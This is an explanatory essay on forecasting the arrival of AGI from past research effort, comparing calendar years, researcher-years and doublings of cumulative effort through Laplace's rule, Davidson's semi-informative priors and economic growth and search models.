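# Years, researcher-years or doublings of effort: what research productivity says about counting trials toward AGI

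## How elapsed effort becomes a forecast of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Building it has been an aim of artificial intelligence research since the field's founding workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Many forecasts of its arrival are based on what current systems can do, how fast they improve, or how much computing power it would take to match a human brain. One family of forecasts instead uses only the effort people have put in so far, the fact that none of it has produced AGI, and a general sense of how long hard research goals take.

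One way to forecast AGI is to treat past effort as a run of failed trials. Each trial is a unit of effort with a constant but unknown chance of producing AGI. The forecaster has to choose the unit, which could be a calendar year, a researcher-year (one year of work by one person), or a fixed percentage increase in all the research done to date. These units accumulate at very different rates in a fast-growing field, so the choice of unit changes the forecast.

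### Laplace's rule of succession

The arithmetic comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1774 studied how to predict an event from its past record alone. He assumed that each trial succeeds with the same unknown chance p, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset. Statisticians call such a starting belief a prior, and this one a uniform prior. After r successes in m trials, averaging over all values of p, weighted by how well each fits the record, gives a chance of (r + 1)/(m + 2) that the next trial succeeds. This is the same as the fraction of successes after adding two imaginary trials before the real ones, one a success and one a failure.

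Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, traces the formula's history and quotes Laplace's notorious sunrise example. Laplace put the start of recorded history 5,000 years back, or 1,826,213 days. Since the sun had risen on every one of those days, he gave odds of 1,826,214 to one that it would rise tomorrow.

Every trial at developing AGI so far has failed. After n failed trials and no successes, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson's 2021 study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), first applies this rule to calendar years. There were 64 failed years from 1956 to the start of 2020, so the next year has a chance of 1/66, or about 1.5%. Each further failure lowers the chance slightly. The probability of sixteen more failures in a row is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies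 to 65/81, or about 80%, leaving roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

When n is zero, before any evidence, the rule gives the first trial a one-half chance of success. Someone applying it at Dartmouth would have put even odds on AGI within a year and, as Davidson calculates, 91% on AGI within ten. Hard research goals take longer than this implies. Davidson lists eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields did reach, and the median time taken was 75 years; the list excludes every goal that nobody reached. If the starting chance is far too high, the chance after 64 failures is still too high, because only those failures have lowered it.

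Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) point out in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* that many scholars, including Laplace himself, saw early on that his rule takes no account of background knowledge. They quote the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who called the rule's probabilities that a pattern will continue "merely minima, which may be augmented by other sources of knowledge". In forecasting AGI, the pattern is failure, and what people know about ambitious research is a good reason to put the chance of another failed year higher than the rule does, at least early on.

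A second defect is that the rule's forecast depends on how time is divided into trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 2/3 chance that the next decade will be quiet too. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or about 52%. The cause is again the 50% chance that the rule assigns to the first trial, which one seismologist applied to the first decade and the other to the first year.

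Sevilla and Erdil solve the slicing problem by letting the slices become infinitely thin. If nothing has happened in T years, the chance that nothing happens in the next t years is then 1/(1 + t/T). After 64 years without AGI, this gives a 20% chance of AGI in the next 16 years, the same as before. The forecast is therefore still as optimistic, as Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge. They warn against using the formula when prior knowledge suggests a long wait and the record is still short.

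### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson's own solution was to keep the machinery and replace the 50%. The generalised version has four inputs.

The *first-trial probability* is the chance of success assigned to the first trial. The number of *virtual successes* determines how fast the chance of success per trial falls as failures accumulate. The *start date* is when the count of failures begins. The *trial definition* is what counts as one trial. Laplace's rule, as applied above, is the special case with a first-trial probability of 1/2, one virtual success, a start date of 1956 and a trial of one calendar year.

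After n failed trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is

E(p) = 1/(γ + n/α)

where

- p is the true, unknown chance of success in each trial, and E(p) is its expected value given the record so far;
- γ (gamma) is 1 divided by the first-trial probability, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 means γ = 300;
- n is the number of failed trials since the start date;
- α (alpha) is the number of virtual successes.

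With γ = 2 and α = 1 this turns back into Laplace's 1/(n + 2).

Davidson's central values for calendar years are a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success and a start in 1956. After 64 failures, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364, just under 0.3%. The chance of failing in all of the next sixteen years is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which simplifies to 363/379. The probability of AGI by 2036 is therefore 4.2%, about a fifth of the figure from Laplace's rule.

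The failures had little effect in that calculation. Sixty-four of them lowered the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364, a drop of less than a fifth, whereas under Laplace's rule they lowered it from 1/2 to 1/66. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from a few decades without success. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is a weak reason to dismiss AGI in the near future, and that anyone whose forecast is very low must have thought the goal extremely hard to begin with.

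So a great deal hangs on the first-trial probability, and the evidence for it is thin. Davidson drew on several reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect: goals that established scientific fields set out to reach, technologies that transformed work and society, and mathematical conjectures, which in one dataset had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. The range that came out was 1/1000 to 1/100. Davidson describes all the arguments for it as fairly weak. Going from one end of that range to the other takes the 2036 forecast from 1.5% to 8.9%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a plain-language guide to the framework, also singles out the choice of reference classes as one of the things that matter most. (The guide gives the central first-trial probability as 4%, which is a slip for 1/300.)

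The other two numerical inputs affect the forecast less. The number of virtual successes represents how sure the forecaster was at the start about the problem's difficulty. The more sure the forecaster was, the less each failure lowers the estimate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and fifty trials then fail. The chance of success on the next trial falls to 1/105 with ten virtual successes, 1/150 with one, and 1/600 with a tenth of one. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1 because the resulting updates look sensible. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/N gives even odds of success within the first N − 1 trials.

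The usual start date is 1956, but one could argue for 1945, the year of the first digital computer, or for about 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, starting in 2000 raises the calendar-year forecast only from 4.2% to 4.8%. At 1/50, the later start raises the forecast much more, because it leaves out the failures between 1956 and 2000, which lower the forecast substantially at that probability.

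All of this assumes that AGI arrives eventually if people keep trying. A forecaster can relax that assumption by giving some probability to AGI being impossible and raising it after each failure. When Davidson started this probability at 20%, it rose to only 23% by 2020 with a first-trial probability of 1/300, but to 67% with a first-trial probability of 1/10. Davidson took the 67% result as another sign that such high first-trial probabilities are wrong.

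The more obvious objection is that research is not a series of identical trials. AGI presumably needs many advances, some of which build on others, so the chance of success was surely lower in 1957 than in 1997. Davidson accepts this and tested models in which several steps had to follow one another. When these models gave the same chance of success over the first hundred years as the model with identical trials, the yearly chances came within a factor of two of each other after about fifty years. But Davidson tried only a few such models, and they agree partly because none of them includes information about how many steps remain. The framework deliberately excludes everything known about what AI systems can do. Davidson lists this exclusion as a weakness, since some people consider that evidence the most important. The result is a starting point for a forecast, to be revised in light of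 that evidence.

### Years, researcher-years or doublings

Counting trials in months instead of years doesn't distort the forecast in this framework, provided the first-trial probability shrinks to match. Both the past and the future then contain twelve times as many trials, so the ratio between them stays the same. Changing the kind of unit, for example from calendar years to researcher-years, does change that ratio.

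The debate uses three definitions of a trial. *Calendar time* counts each year as one trial, however many people are working. *Raw effort* counts each researcher-year as one trial, so a field with a thousand researchers completes a thousand trials a year. *Log effort* counts each equal percentage increase in cumulative effort as one trial, where cumulative effort is all the researcher-years spent on the goal up to a given date. The name comes from the logarithm, which turns equal percentage increases into equal distances. Whether the increase is 1% or a doubling makes no real difference, just as it makes no real difference whether calendar time is counted in months or years.

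An invented field shows how they differ. Say it has used up 1,000 researcher-years over four decades and now employs 100 people.

| One further year of work | Calendar years | Researcher-years | Doublings of cumulative effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 researchers, starting now | 1 | 100 | 0.14 |
| 200 researchers, starting now | 1 | 200 | 0.26 |
| 100 researchers, after ten more years at that size | 1 | 100 | 0.07 |

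Doubling the staff in a given year leaves the calendar count unchanged, doubles the raw count and nearly doubles the log count. If the workforce stops growing, each year adds less to the log count, because the same 100 researcher-years are a smaller fraction of the cumulative effort. For the log count to rise by the same amount every year, the workforce has to grow at a steady percentage rate.

When a field grows steadily, counting log effort is much like counting calendar years, except that the number of trials per year depends on the growth rate. Davidson set the two counts to give identical forecasts for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, then used a growth rate of about 11% for AI, which gave more trials per year. Given that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020, Davidson's central estimate of the probability that it would arrive by 2036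 was 4% counting calendar years and 8% counting log effort.

Counting raw effort gives a different forecast in a growing field. If cumulative researcher-years rise by 11% a year, every new year adds trials equal to 11% of all the trials before it, and the chance of success in the coming year settles at around 10%, where it would remain even after a thousand years of failure. Davidson considers this unreasonable and rejects raw effort partly for that reason. The objection has some force, but it concerns the shape of the forecast rather than how research works. If each researcher-year did have the same chance of success as the last, the odd-looking curve would be correct.

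The units also treat parallel and serial work differently. A hundred people working for one year and one person working for a hundred years both add a hundred researcher-years, and they add equally to log effort if they start from the same total. Counted in calendar years, however, the first is one trial and the second is a hundred. There is reason to think the truth lies somewhere between, because a hundred people can test a hundred ideas at once, but they may also duplicate one another's work, and nobody can design the experiment that follows from a result until the result is in. Davidson concedes that log effort leaves out the benefit of spreading research over time. Davidson's study also considered a compromise, in which the number of trials in a year rises with the logarithm of that year's workforce. This assumes diminishing returns to adding people within a year but none from one year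 to the next. Davidson thought its results plausible but its theoretical basis weaker.

The choice of unit depends on two empirical questions. The first is whether past progress makes new progress harder. If it does, a researcher-year today achieves less than one in 1956, and counting them equally overstates how much trying the field is now doing. Davidson's case for log effort, which rests on a growth model of research, doesn't require researchers to have become less productive. It assumes that each further 1% gain in technology takes more research than the last, which can hold even if past progress makes researchers somewhat more productive, and that every such gain has the same chance of producing AGI. The second question is whether having more researchers at once brings success sooner. If it barely does, calendar years are the better unit, and the rapid growth of AI research should hardly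 change the forecast. If it does, counting years misses most of what has changed since Dartmouth.

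## A growth model that contains all three units

Economists who study long-run growth use an equation that treats these two questions separately. It gives the speed of technological progress as

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

where

- A is the level of technology reached so far, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising;
- L is the number of researchers at work;
- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall pace;
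- λ (lambda) is the percentage rise in the speed of progress when the number of researchers rises by 1%;
- φ (phi) is the percentage change in the speed of progress when the level of technology is 1% higher and the number of researchers is the same.

Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, makes progress 1.41 times as fast if λ is 0.5, and makes no difference if λ is 0. Past progress helps new research if φ is positive, for instance by supplying better tools, and hinders it if φ is negative, perhaps because people found the easy ideas first.

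A is abstract, so anyone using the equation has to choose a measure for it. For a whole economy, the usual choice is output per unit of labour and capital combined. For AI, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a system to a given standard. By one simple measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

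### Romer's version and Jones's

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) used an earlier, simpler version of the equation, with both exponents set to 1, so that dA/dt = δLA. Dividing by A gives a percentage growth rate of δL, so an economy that permanently doubles its research staff also permanently doubles its growth rate.

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this prediction doesn't fit the record of industrialised economies, where the number of researchers kept rising and growth did not speed up to match. Jones's modified version lets φ be below 1. The percentage growth rate is then

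(dA/dt)/A = δ · L^λ / A^(1−φ)

The denominator rises as technology advances, so a workforce of fixed size produces a falling percentage growth rate. Growth holds steady only if L^λ rises as fast as A^(1−φ). In the long run, technology therefore grows at λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of the workforce. This ratio is the return to research. With a return of 0.3, a workforce growing at 4% a year yields technology growing at 1.2% a year.

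In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) calculate how much research effort would have to grow to produce a century's worth of progress in a decade. They set λ at 0.75, φ at −1.4 (their equation uses β, which is 1 − φ) and the normal growth of the workforce at 4% a year. Progress ten times as fast from the first day takes 21.5 times as many researchers, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. To keep up that speed as ideas get harder to find, the workforce must then grow at 40% a year, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. The total increase is a little over 600-fold. If λ were 0.2, the initial jump alone would have to be 100,000-fold.

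### From effort to technology

The equation gives the speed of progress at each moment. Counting trials requires the total progress that a given history of research has produced. To find it, first move everything involving A to one side:

A^(−φ) · dA/dt = δ · L^λ

Then add up each side over time, from the start of research to the present. The right-hand side becomes δ times *effective effort*, written E, which is the sum over time of L^λ. If φ is below 1 and technology started from a level low enough to ignore, the left-hand side becomes A^(1−φ)/(1 − φ). So

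A^(1−φ) = (1 − φ) · δ · E

and raising both sides to the power 1/(1 − φ) gives

A = k · E^(1/(1−φ))

where k is a constant.

The amount each year adds to effective effort, E, depends on λ. If λ is 1, each year adds the number of people working that year, so E is cumulative researcher-years. If λ is 0, each year adds one however many people are working, so E is elapsed time in years. For values in between, a larger workforce adds more each year, but less than proportionally. With λ at 0.5, a hundred people working for a year add 10 to E, while one person working for a hundred years adds 100.

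Because A is a power of E, a given percentage increase in effective effort always raises technology by a fixed percentage that depends on φ. In Davidson's example, φ is 0.5, so the power is 2 and 1% more effort raises technology by 2.01%. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's φ of −1.4, the power is 0.42 and 1% more effort raises technology by about 0.42%.

At exactly φ = 1, the left-hand side instead adds up to the logarithm of A, so each *unit* of effective effort raises technology by the same percentage, whether it is the tenth researcher-year or the thousandth. Cunningham and colleagues call this a knife-edge. With a fixed workforce, growth slows toward zero if φ is below 1 and speeds up if φ is above 1.

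### From technology to AGI

The growth model includes technology, A, but not AGI, so Davidson adds the premise that each 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Combining this premise with the two exponents gives a unit of effort for each extreme case.

| | φ below 1 | φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **λ = 1** | Percentage increases in cumulative researcher-years (log effort) | Researcher-years (raw effort) |
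| **λ = 0** | Percentage increases in elapsed time | Calendar years |

Log effort and calendar years correspond to different values of both exponents. Within this model, counting calendar years means assuming that extra researchers add nothing and that each percentage gain in technology is as easy as the last. Someone who accepts the first assumption but thinks research gets harder should count percentage increases in elapsed time. The second 64 years of AI research would then count as one doubling, as would the 128 years after that. This is close to the time-invariant form of Laplace's rule, in which the chance of success also depends only on the ratio of future time to past time.

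Counting raw effort requires φ to be exactly 1, and Davidson rejects it partly because no evidence supports that value. The long-run record of research suggests that φ is below 1, and λ is probably between 0 and 1. If so, the unit that best fits the model is a percentage increase in effective effort. This unit is not one of the four in the table, but it lies between the two in the left-hand column.

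The premise about AGI could be wrong, though. Each equal *absolute* rise in A might instead have the same chance of success. Going from 100 to 101 would then count as much as going from 1 to 2, and the doubling from 100 to 200 would have a hundred times the chance of the doubling from 1 to 2. Under this premise, we would expect impressive breakthroughs to become more frequent with each successive 1% of progress, and Davidson objects that they don't seem to. The premise also concentrates the forecast on a narrow range of technology levels, which suits someone who already knows roughly how hard AGI is, but Davidson's own uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude.

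Davidson treats the rival premise as a possible justification for raw effort. It gives raw effort only if λ is 1 and φ is 0, because only then does each researcher-year add the same amount to A. Under raw effort, each doubling of cumulative effort counts twice as much as the one before, and under log effort, each counts the same. If φ is −1.4, each doubling adds about a third more to A than the one before, so the rival premise would be closer to log effort. The two premises give more similar results when research gets harder quickly.

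Percentages are also preferable because nobody knows the natural scale for A, and the rival premise gives different answers on different scales. If one economist measures technology by A and another by A squared, equal absolute steps for one are unequal for the other. Equal percentage steps stay equal, because a 1% rise in A is always a 2.01% rise in A squared. The second economist would estimate a different φ, but on the same side of 1, so the table would still hold. This doesn't extend to a score with a ceiling, such as the share of human jobs that a system can do. Such a score isn't a power of algorithmic efficiency, so a 1% rise in one needn't correspond to any fixed percentage rise in the other.

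Growth data can't settle the matter either, because they contain no cases of AGI. They are evidence about φ and λ, but the premise that links technology to AGI is still a judgement about what progress is like.

### Steady growth hides the difference

Suppose a field's workforce has grown by 11% a year for a long time. Its cumulative researcher-years then also grow by 11% a year and double every 6.6 years. Each calendar year adds the same amount of log effort, about 0.15 of a doubling, so counting calendar years can agree with counting doublings. At 4.3% a year, the rate Davidson took as typical of research, a doubling takes 16.5 years.

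The growth has to be long-standing because the cumulative total includes all earlier work. If AI research had started from nothing in 1956, the first researcher-year would have increased the total by an infinite percentage, and so counted as an infinite number of trials. Davidson avoids this by assuming that some relevant work had already been done by then and that the total was already growing as fast as the workforce.

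Steady growth also explains why Davidson could leave λ out of the calculation. When the workforce grows at a steady rate, effective effort grows at about λ times that rate, so halving λ halves the number of trials per year in both AI and the average field. According to a note to the Open Philanthropy study, only the comparison between the two affects the result. A field growing at 11% has about two and a half times as many trials per year as one growing at 4.3%, provided λ is above 0 and the same in both.

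Log effort counts cumulative researcher-years, which are the right total only when λ is 1, so it leaves out the benefit of spreading research over time. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that with λ at 0.75, multiplying research effort by 100 for one year speeds up that year's progress only about 30 times. The same number of researcher-years spread over a century at the original staffing would achieve about three times as much, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. This omission matters little while growth is steady, because recent years always make up the same share of the total, but it matters more in a sudden boom, when much more of the work is done in a few years.

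### When growth changes

The units diverge most obviously when a workforce stops growing, because each year then adds less log effort than the last. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly points out that a fixed population of researchers cannot sustain exponential technological growth in a model of this kind.

Davidson calculated how this affects a forecast, assuming that AI's workforce grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays the same size, and that the first-trial probability is the central 1/300 a year. Counting either calendar years or log effort then gives a 67% chance that AGI takes more than 150 years from the 1956 start. The chance that it takes more than 10,000 years is 3% counting calendar years and 51% counting log effort. Someone who counts log effort can therefore expect AGI either fairly soon or not for a very long time, depending largely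 on whether it arrives before the workforce stops growing.

A rise in the workforce's growth rate takes time to have its full effect on how fast cumulative effort doubles. Suppose the workforce grew by 11% a year until 2020 and by 16% a year from then until 2036. Cumulative effort would double 3.0 times over those sixteen years, compared with 2.4 times if growth had stayed at 11% and 3.4 times if it had always been 16%. It falls short of 3.4 because the slower growth before 2020 left a large total relative to the workforce at the time, and new researchers take time to outweigh it.

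λ matters most in a boom. Suppose that after long growth at 11% a year, a field's workforce doubles every year for five years, ending 32 times as large. How many years of ordinary growth would it have taken to make the same progress?

If the workforce at the start of the boom is set to 1 and λ is 1, the earlier years of 11% growth have left a cumulative total of 9.6, equal to 9.6 years of work by that workforce. The boom adds 44.7, bringing the total to 54.3. That is 5.7 times the total before the boom, an increase that would take 16.6 years if cumulative effort grew at 11% a year.

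Suppose λ is 0.2. In ordinary times, a workforce growing at 11% a year raises L^0.2 by only 2.1% a year, so effective effort builds up slowly and totals 47.9 before the boom. During the boom, the 32-fold increase in people only doubles L^0.2. The five years of the boom add 7.2, or 15% of the earlier total. Ordinary growth would have taken 6.7 years to add the same amount.

| λ | Ordinary years of progress made in the five-year boom |
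|---|---|
| 1 | 16.6 |
| 0.75 | 13.5 |
| 0.5 | 10.2 |
| 0.2 | 6.7 |
| 0 | 5 |

These figures don't depend on φ, because reaching a given level of technology takes the same effective effort whether that effort comes in a boom or gradually. The table therefore compares only how long the effort takes to accumulate. The figures also don't depend on the premise about AGI, but they do assume that new researchers are as good as existing ones from their first day.

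Suppose that after the boom the workforce goes back to growing at 11% a year, but from its new size. It will always be 19 times as large as it would have been without the boom. For any λ above 0, the field eventually runs 28 years ahead of its old path, because a workforce growing at 11% a year takes 28 years to become 19 times as large. How soon it gets that far ahead depends on λ. If λ is 1, the field has half of that lead within eight months of the end of the boom. If λ is 0.2, reaching half takes another 24 years. With φ below 1, the lead stops growing once it reaches 28 years. In the terms Jones (1998) uses in *Growth*, a larger population then affects the long-run level but not the long-run growth rate.

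λ may therefore matter little in a forecast for the next century, but it matters in one for the ten years after a hiring boom. If λ is low, most of the progress the new researchers will bring is still to come, and a forecast that counts them at full value from the start predicts AGI too early.

Even a well-measured λ might not apply to a sudden surge in research effort. The equation assumes that λ is the same for any number of researchers, so enough of them could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. However many engineers join a robot factory, they won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they need several rounds of finding, installing and testing improvements. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually limited past progress more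 than the need for successive rounds has. A λ estimated from ordinary growth could therefore be about right for ordinary growth but too high for a surge.

MacAskill and Moorhouse, who credit Trammell with the point, tried a version in which the growth rate of technology rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers. They chose it to match a λ of 0.75 at today's numbers and left out the effect of ideas getting harder to find. A ten-million-fold increase in researchers then multiplies annual growth by about 13, from 1.5% to 19.6%. With a constant λ of 0.75, the same increase would multiply growth by about 178,000. The 32-fold boom in the example would make progress 13 times as fast under the constant exponent, but only 3.6 times as fast under the logarithm.

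## A constant chance of success per doubling of research

The growth equation supports counting trials in log effort only if we also assume that every 1% rise in technology has the same chance of producing AGI. Two other arguments support log effort without the equation. One treats research as a search through possible ideas, most of which turn out no better than what people already have. The other is that someone who can't say within a factor of a thousand how much work AGI needs has little reason to think it more likely to arrive in one doubling of effort than in the next.

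### New records in a random search

Suppose researchers draw ideas at random from a fixed pool, and the quality of each idea has nothing to do with the ideas drawn before it. The first idea is automatically the best so far. The second has a 1/2 chance of beating it. The third has a 1/3 chance of being the best of the three, since any of them is equally likely to be the best. In general the nth idea sets a new record with probability 1/n, so the expected number of records in n draws is

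1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

This sum is close to the natural logarithm of n plus 0.58. Ten draws produce 2.9 records on average, a thousand produce 7.5 and a million produce 14.4. Each doubling of the number of draws adds about 0.7 of a record, however many draws came before. Each doubling also has an even chance of producing at least one new record, because the best idea is equally likely to be in either half of the draws. These results don't depend on how quality is spread across the pool, because only the ranking matters.

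If every record has the same chance of being AGI, then every doubling of research has the same chance of producing AGI as any other doubling. A 10% chance per record gives about a 7% chance per doubling.

But if AGI requires an idea above some fixed quality, and the forecaster knows what share of the pool is good enough, then every draw has the same known chance of success. Trials should then be counted in researcher-years. Random search therefore favours log effort only when the forecaster doesn't know how good an idea has to be, and thinks each new record is as likely as the last to be good enough.

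### Kortum's explanation of flat patenting

The economist Samuel Kortum used a search model in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) to explain why the number of patents in American industry had stayed roughly constant over the previous forty years while the number of researchers had risen sharply. In the model, an invention earns a patent only if it improves on the best existing technique. When the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, cumulative research doubles at regular intervals. Each doubling brings the same number of such improvements, so the rate of patenting stays constant.

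The number of records doesn't determine their size, so Kortum also had to assume how quality is distributed in the pool of ideas. He chose a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an idea's quality exceeds A is (X/A)^θ, where X is the lowest quality in the pool and θ (theta) sets how rare very good ideas are. If θ is 2, ideas at least twice as good are a quarter as common. *Innovation as a search process*, a set of lecture notes on Kortum's model, shows that with this distribution the average improvement is 1/(θ − 1) of the current best, however good that is. If θ is 5, each record is on average 25% better than the one before.

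Steady patenting then goes with steady percentage growth in productivity. Other pools give the same number of records but different growth. If quality follows an exponential distribution, the average record adds a fixed amount to productivity, which is a shrinking percentage as productivity rises. If quality has a maximum, the gains shrink toward zero.

With a fixed Pareto pool, the search model reproduces the growth equation, with λ = 1 and φ = 1 − θ. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a φ of −1.4, which corresponds to a θ of 2.4. The model therefore explains why the growth equation might hold, but the two aren't independent evidence for log effort. The patent record is also weaker support than it seemed in 1997, because American patenting has surged since the mid-1980s and patent counts depend on law and business strategy as well as invention.

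### When discoveries improve the search

A fixed pool of ideas is implausible because researchers learn from what works and stop looking at ideas far below the current standard. The lecture notes therefore consider a model where the worst idea researchers might draw improves in proportion to the best one found so far. Each draw then keeps the same chance of setting a record, and a workforce of constant size produces steady growth forever. This is the φ = 1 case, which favours counting trials by raw effort. Kortum also let the pool improve with research, but by less, and in that model long-run growth still requires a growing population.

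The chance of success per doubling of research can stay constant even if researchers learn a good deal as they go. Suppose the chance that a draw exceeds any given high standard rises in proportion to the research already done. The average number of records per doubling then rises from 0.7 to 1.4, but it is still the same for every doubling. Duplicated work lowers the average. If the number of distinct ideas grows only as the 0.75 power of effort, each doubling brings about 0.5 records. The draws don't need to be independent, as long as the effective number of draws grows as some power of effort. The chance per doubling stops being constant if the pool of ideas runs out, or if each discovery multiplies the number of useful things to try next.

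Ideas built from older ideas might multiply in that way. Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) models invention as the pairing of existing ideas, where each successful pair can be paired again. Jones's later *Recipes and Economic Growth* counts every possible combination of ingredients, so one new ingredient doubles the number of recipes. If researchers can find the best recipe, each new ingredient has a 50% chance of producing one better than all earlier recipes, whether it is the tenth ingredient or the thousandth. Jones shows that growth can then be steady without a Pareto distribution.

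If each ingredient takes the same amount of research, equal numbers of researcher-years bring equal numbers of records, so counting records now supports counting trials in researcher-years. But fifty ingredients make more than a quadrillion recipes, and nobody can try them all. Weitzman expected that the capacity to develop ideas would eventually limit growth, rather than the supply of combinations. If so, only the combinations people actually try count as draws, and returns are logarithmic again unless researchers also get much better at choosing which combinations to try.

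### Not knowing how hard the problem is

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt asked how to value work on goals such as economical fusion power, the Goldbach conjecture in number theory and machine superintelligence. Someone with very little idea of a problem's difficulty might think it equally likely to need 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years or 100,000 to 200,000. Each doubling of effort is then equally likely to be the one that solves the problem, and the expected benefit of the work rises with the logarithm of the resources spent.

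The shares can't stay equal over an unlimited range, since they would add up to more than 100%. The Global Priorities Project version of the post suggests choosing a plausible range and spreading the probability evenly across its doublings. If the range for AGI is 1,000 to a billion researcher-years, it contains about 20 doublings, each with a 5% share. If research reaches 100,000 researcher-years without success, the next doubling has a 7.5% chance of success. After 100 million researcher-years without success, the chance is 30%, because little of the range is left.

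In Davidson's framework, by contrast, failure lowers the estimated chance of success per doubling, and there is no upper limit on the difficulty. Davidson accepts that the framework suits only people who don't have such a limit in mind. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a goal will take no more than 20 further orders of magnitude of effort. If each order of magnitude is a trial and there is one virtual success, the framework must put more than half the probability in the first three orders of magnitude to leave only 10% beyond the twentieth. Davidson recommends that anyone with an upper limit in mind spread their probability evenly over orders of magnitude.

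A known minimum amount of work also breaks the pattern. The Global Priorities Project post describes a task with one part of unknown difficulty and a predictable part of difficulty 1,000. If the unknown difficulty ranges from 1 to a million, with equal weight on each order of magnitude, the first 1,000 units of effort have no chance of success. The next 1,000 have a 50% chance, because they are enough whenever the unknown difficulty is below 1,000. The doubling after that adds 8 percentage points to the total chance of success, and the amount added by later doublings falls towards 5. For AGI, the predictable part might include building data centres or running long experiments.

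A follow-up post by Cotton-Barratt considers whole research fields rather than single problems. If each problem in a field is 10% harder than the last and researchers solve the easiest first, each doubling of cumulative effort eventually solves about seven more. This explanation for logarithmic returns assumes that difficulties span many orders of magnitude, though it doesn't seem to depend on ignorance. *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly objects that the picture of researchers picking low-hanging fruit largely assumes its conclusion. It also describes a case in which returns are worse than logarithmic. If the promise of different lines of inquiry falls by orders of magnitude and researchers pursue the best first, total progress has a ceiling, though it may look much like logarithmic growth for a long time.

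Ignorance also doesn't determine which input to count. Someone equally unsure how many years AGI will take could give equal weight to each doubling of elapsed time, the unit that fits the growth model when λ is 0 and φ is below 1. A forecaster who prefers doublings of researcher-years needs some reason to think that adding researchers brings success sooner.

### Three ways to count researchers

Davidson compared raw effort and log effort with a compromise based on the logarithm of each year's workforce. The table shows all three for a workforce that grows by 11% a year indefinitely, with the compromise starting from a single researcher. All three assume one virtual success and a 25% chance of AGI in the first century, which is the chance that Davidson's central first-trial probability implies when each calendar year is a trial.

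| Unit | Chance of AGI by year 50 | Chance by year 100 | Year when the chance reaches 75% | Chance in the next year after 1,000 years of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years | 0.2% | 25% | 121 | 10% |
| Logarithm of each year's workforce | 8% | 25% | 300 | 0.2% |
| Logarithm of cumulative researcher-years | 14% | 25% | 900 | 0.08% |

Counting trials in researcher-years puts half of the probability into the 21 years between year 100 and year 121. Davidson objects that someone deeply unsure how hard AGI is should not favour one short period so strongly. The probability is so concentrated because, with one virtual success, its middle half covers only a ninefold range of researcher-years, which an exponentially growing field passes through quickly.

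The 10% persists for a related reason. If trials are counted in raw effort, with one virtual success, the chance of success per doubling tends towards a constant 50% as failures accumulate, and a growing field keeps doubling. If trials are counted in log effort, the estimated chance starts much lower, at about 6% per doubling on Davidson's central assumptions, and falls as doublings fail. It falls because the true chance is assumed to be constant but unknown, so the forecaster has to learn it from the results.

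Both oddities depend on the prior as well as the unit. With a prior of a tenth of a virtual success, raw effort would spread the middle half of its probability over about 106 years and give a long-run chance of 1% a year. Davidson also notes that a forecaster could give raw effort some weight alongside other units, and reduce that weight as failures accumulate. These fixes make raw effort behave more like log effort, so the odd forecasts are a reason to be much less sure how many researcher-years AGI requires, but not evidence that a researcher-year achieves less than it used to.

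None of the three units accounts for why the workforce grew. As Davidson points out, people probably joined AI research because earlier work had gone well, so rapid hiring is evidence of progress.

### Where to start counting

Measuring effort in doublings requires an estimate of the relevant work done before the count begins, but the result is not very sensitive to that estimate. Suppose a field has used a million researcher-years. If it began with the equivalent of 10 researcher-years, it has gone through 16.6 doublings without success; if it began with 1,000, it has gone through 10. With an initial chance of 6% per doubling and one virtual success, the next doubling has a 3.0% chance of success in the first case and 3.8% in the second.

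As with calendar years, a later start changes the estimate more for someone who began with high expectations. When trials are counted in log effort, Davidson's high estimate for AGI by 2036 rises from 15% to 25% if the count starts in 2000 instead of 1956.

The choice of which fields to count can matter more than the choice of starting date. If another million researcher-years of work in neighbouring fields also contributed to AI, the next million spent on AI raises the relevant total from two million to three million, which is only 0.58 of a doubling. Someone who counts all of computer science as work towards AGI will therefore find far fewer trials in a hiring boom than someone who counts only AI researchers.

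### A million years without AGI

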